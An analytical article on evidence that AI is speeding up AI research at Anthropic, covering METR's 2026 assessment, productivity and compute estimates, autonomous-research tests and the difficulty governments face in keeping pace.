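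The public can check only part of what METR found. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but thought it was the right decision, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

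METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

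Anthropic's own public estimates had been slightly lower. In August the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put its central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. These estimates are closer to each other than their public descriptions make them seem, because "not yet 2" and "about 2" can describe almost the same number.

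Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research is automated. The company sorts its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weights them by the staff time they take, and rates how far AI has taken over each. It said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is another self-reported figure, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

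The index can't explain a doubling of speed by itself. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, then by Amdahl's law, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the rest of the work. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

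Anthropic staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That increase would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per ECI point if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

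METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them quickly, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because the company's summary had counted a missing response as a negative one.

### More AI or more chips?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although it was very unsure of the figure and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that compute for training hadn't started growing faster. It saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

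If software drives half of AI progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. With equal weights and fixed compute for experiments, Davidson's formula implies that this would take 9 times the research labour at *ρ* = 0, 12 times at −0.2, and 22 times at −0.4. The staff's estimate of 12 falls within that range but is far too unreliable to show which value is right. A threefold speed-up is well below the formula's ceilings of 32 at −0.2 and 5.7 at −0.4, so it doesn't show whether research would hit a ceiling.

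A threefold speed-up would rule out a ceiling of 2 only if Anthropic achieved it without unusual growth in compute for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

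Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, though he says his conclusion doesn't depend on it:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling research compute as well makes it twice as fast, and the extra compute accounts for 45% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If 45% of METR's 80% came from extra compute, AI itself would account for the remaining 44 percentage points.

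Anthropic's accounts show that its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. This supports Tadepalli's argument only if compute for research grew faster than in earlier years, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show whether it did.

A laboratory that speeds up by adding both AI and chips hasn't overcome the compute constraint, because it would lose much of the gain if it couldn't get more chips. One could still give AI credit for the extra chips, since AI made them worth buying.

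### Research that AI does by itself

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

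Two case studies are very little evidence, but this is one of the few tests in which no one at the agents' developer judged the work. It also used questions with no published answers for the agents to copy. The results fit McCandlish's reading of METR's report, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

Other studies differ on which part of research is hardest for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which human experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. An idea that looks good to a reviewer can also fail when somebody tests it, and testing takes compute.

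In a September 2026 essay asking where the intelligence explosion was, Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed flat results on real research tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, which covers a different company and depends heavily on well-specified tasks. Models could improve quickly on problems with clear answers while making little progress at deciding what to study. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

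### Moving faster than governments

Automated research happens inside companies, where governments have little information about it. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up Anthropic had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR also included three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Both figures exceeded the 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up that Greenblatt had expected for the year. A legislator who looked only at public models might not have noticed an acceleration.

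Laws also take a long time to come into force. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a law on frontier developers that takes effect in January 2027. If time horizons double about every four months, the tasks AI can do become at least six times as long in a year. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, predicted a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass and come into force might take effect just as the technology it was meant to regulate becomes obsolete.

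Companies can also be late to recognize that their models have crossed their own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A law that relied on companies to report reaching such a threshold would depend on how they interpreted uncertain evidence.

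However, governments don't always need new laws to act. The order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June used existing export-control powers. Automation can also lead to restrictions, because laboratories that let agents do more of their research may have more security incidents like those that caused most of the halts of 2026.

Governments can also act on chips and buildings, which are much easier to see than unreleased models. Automated research does little for a laboratory that can't get an export licence or a connection to the grid. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours regulations that restrict compute for research, because slower growth in compute would reduce the gain from AI researchers even if those researchers kept improving.
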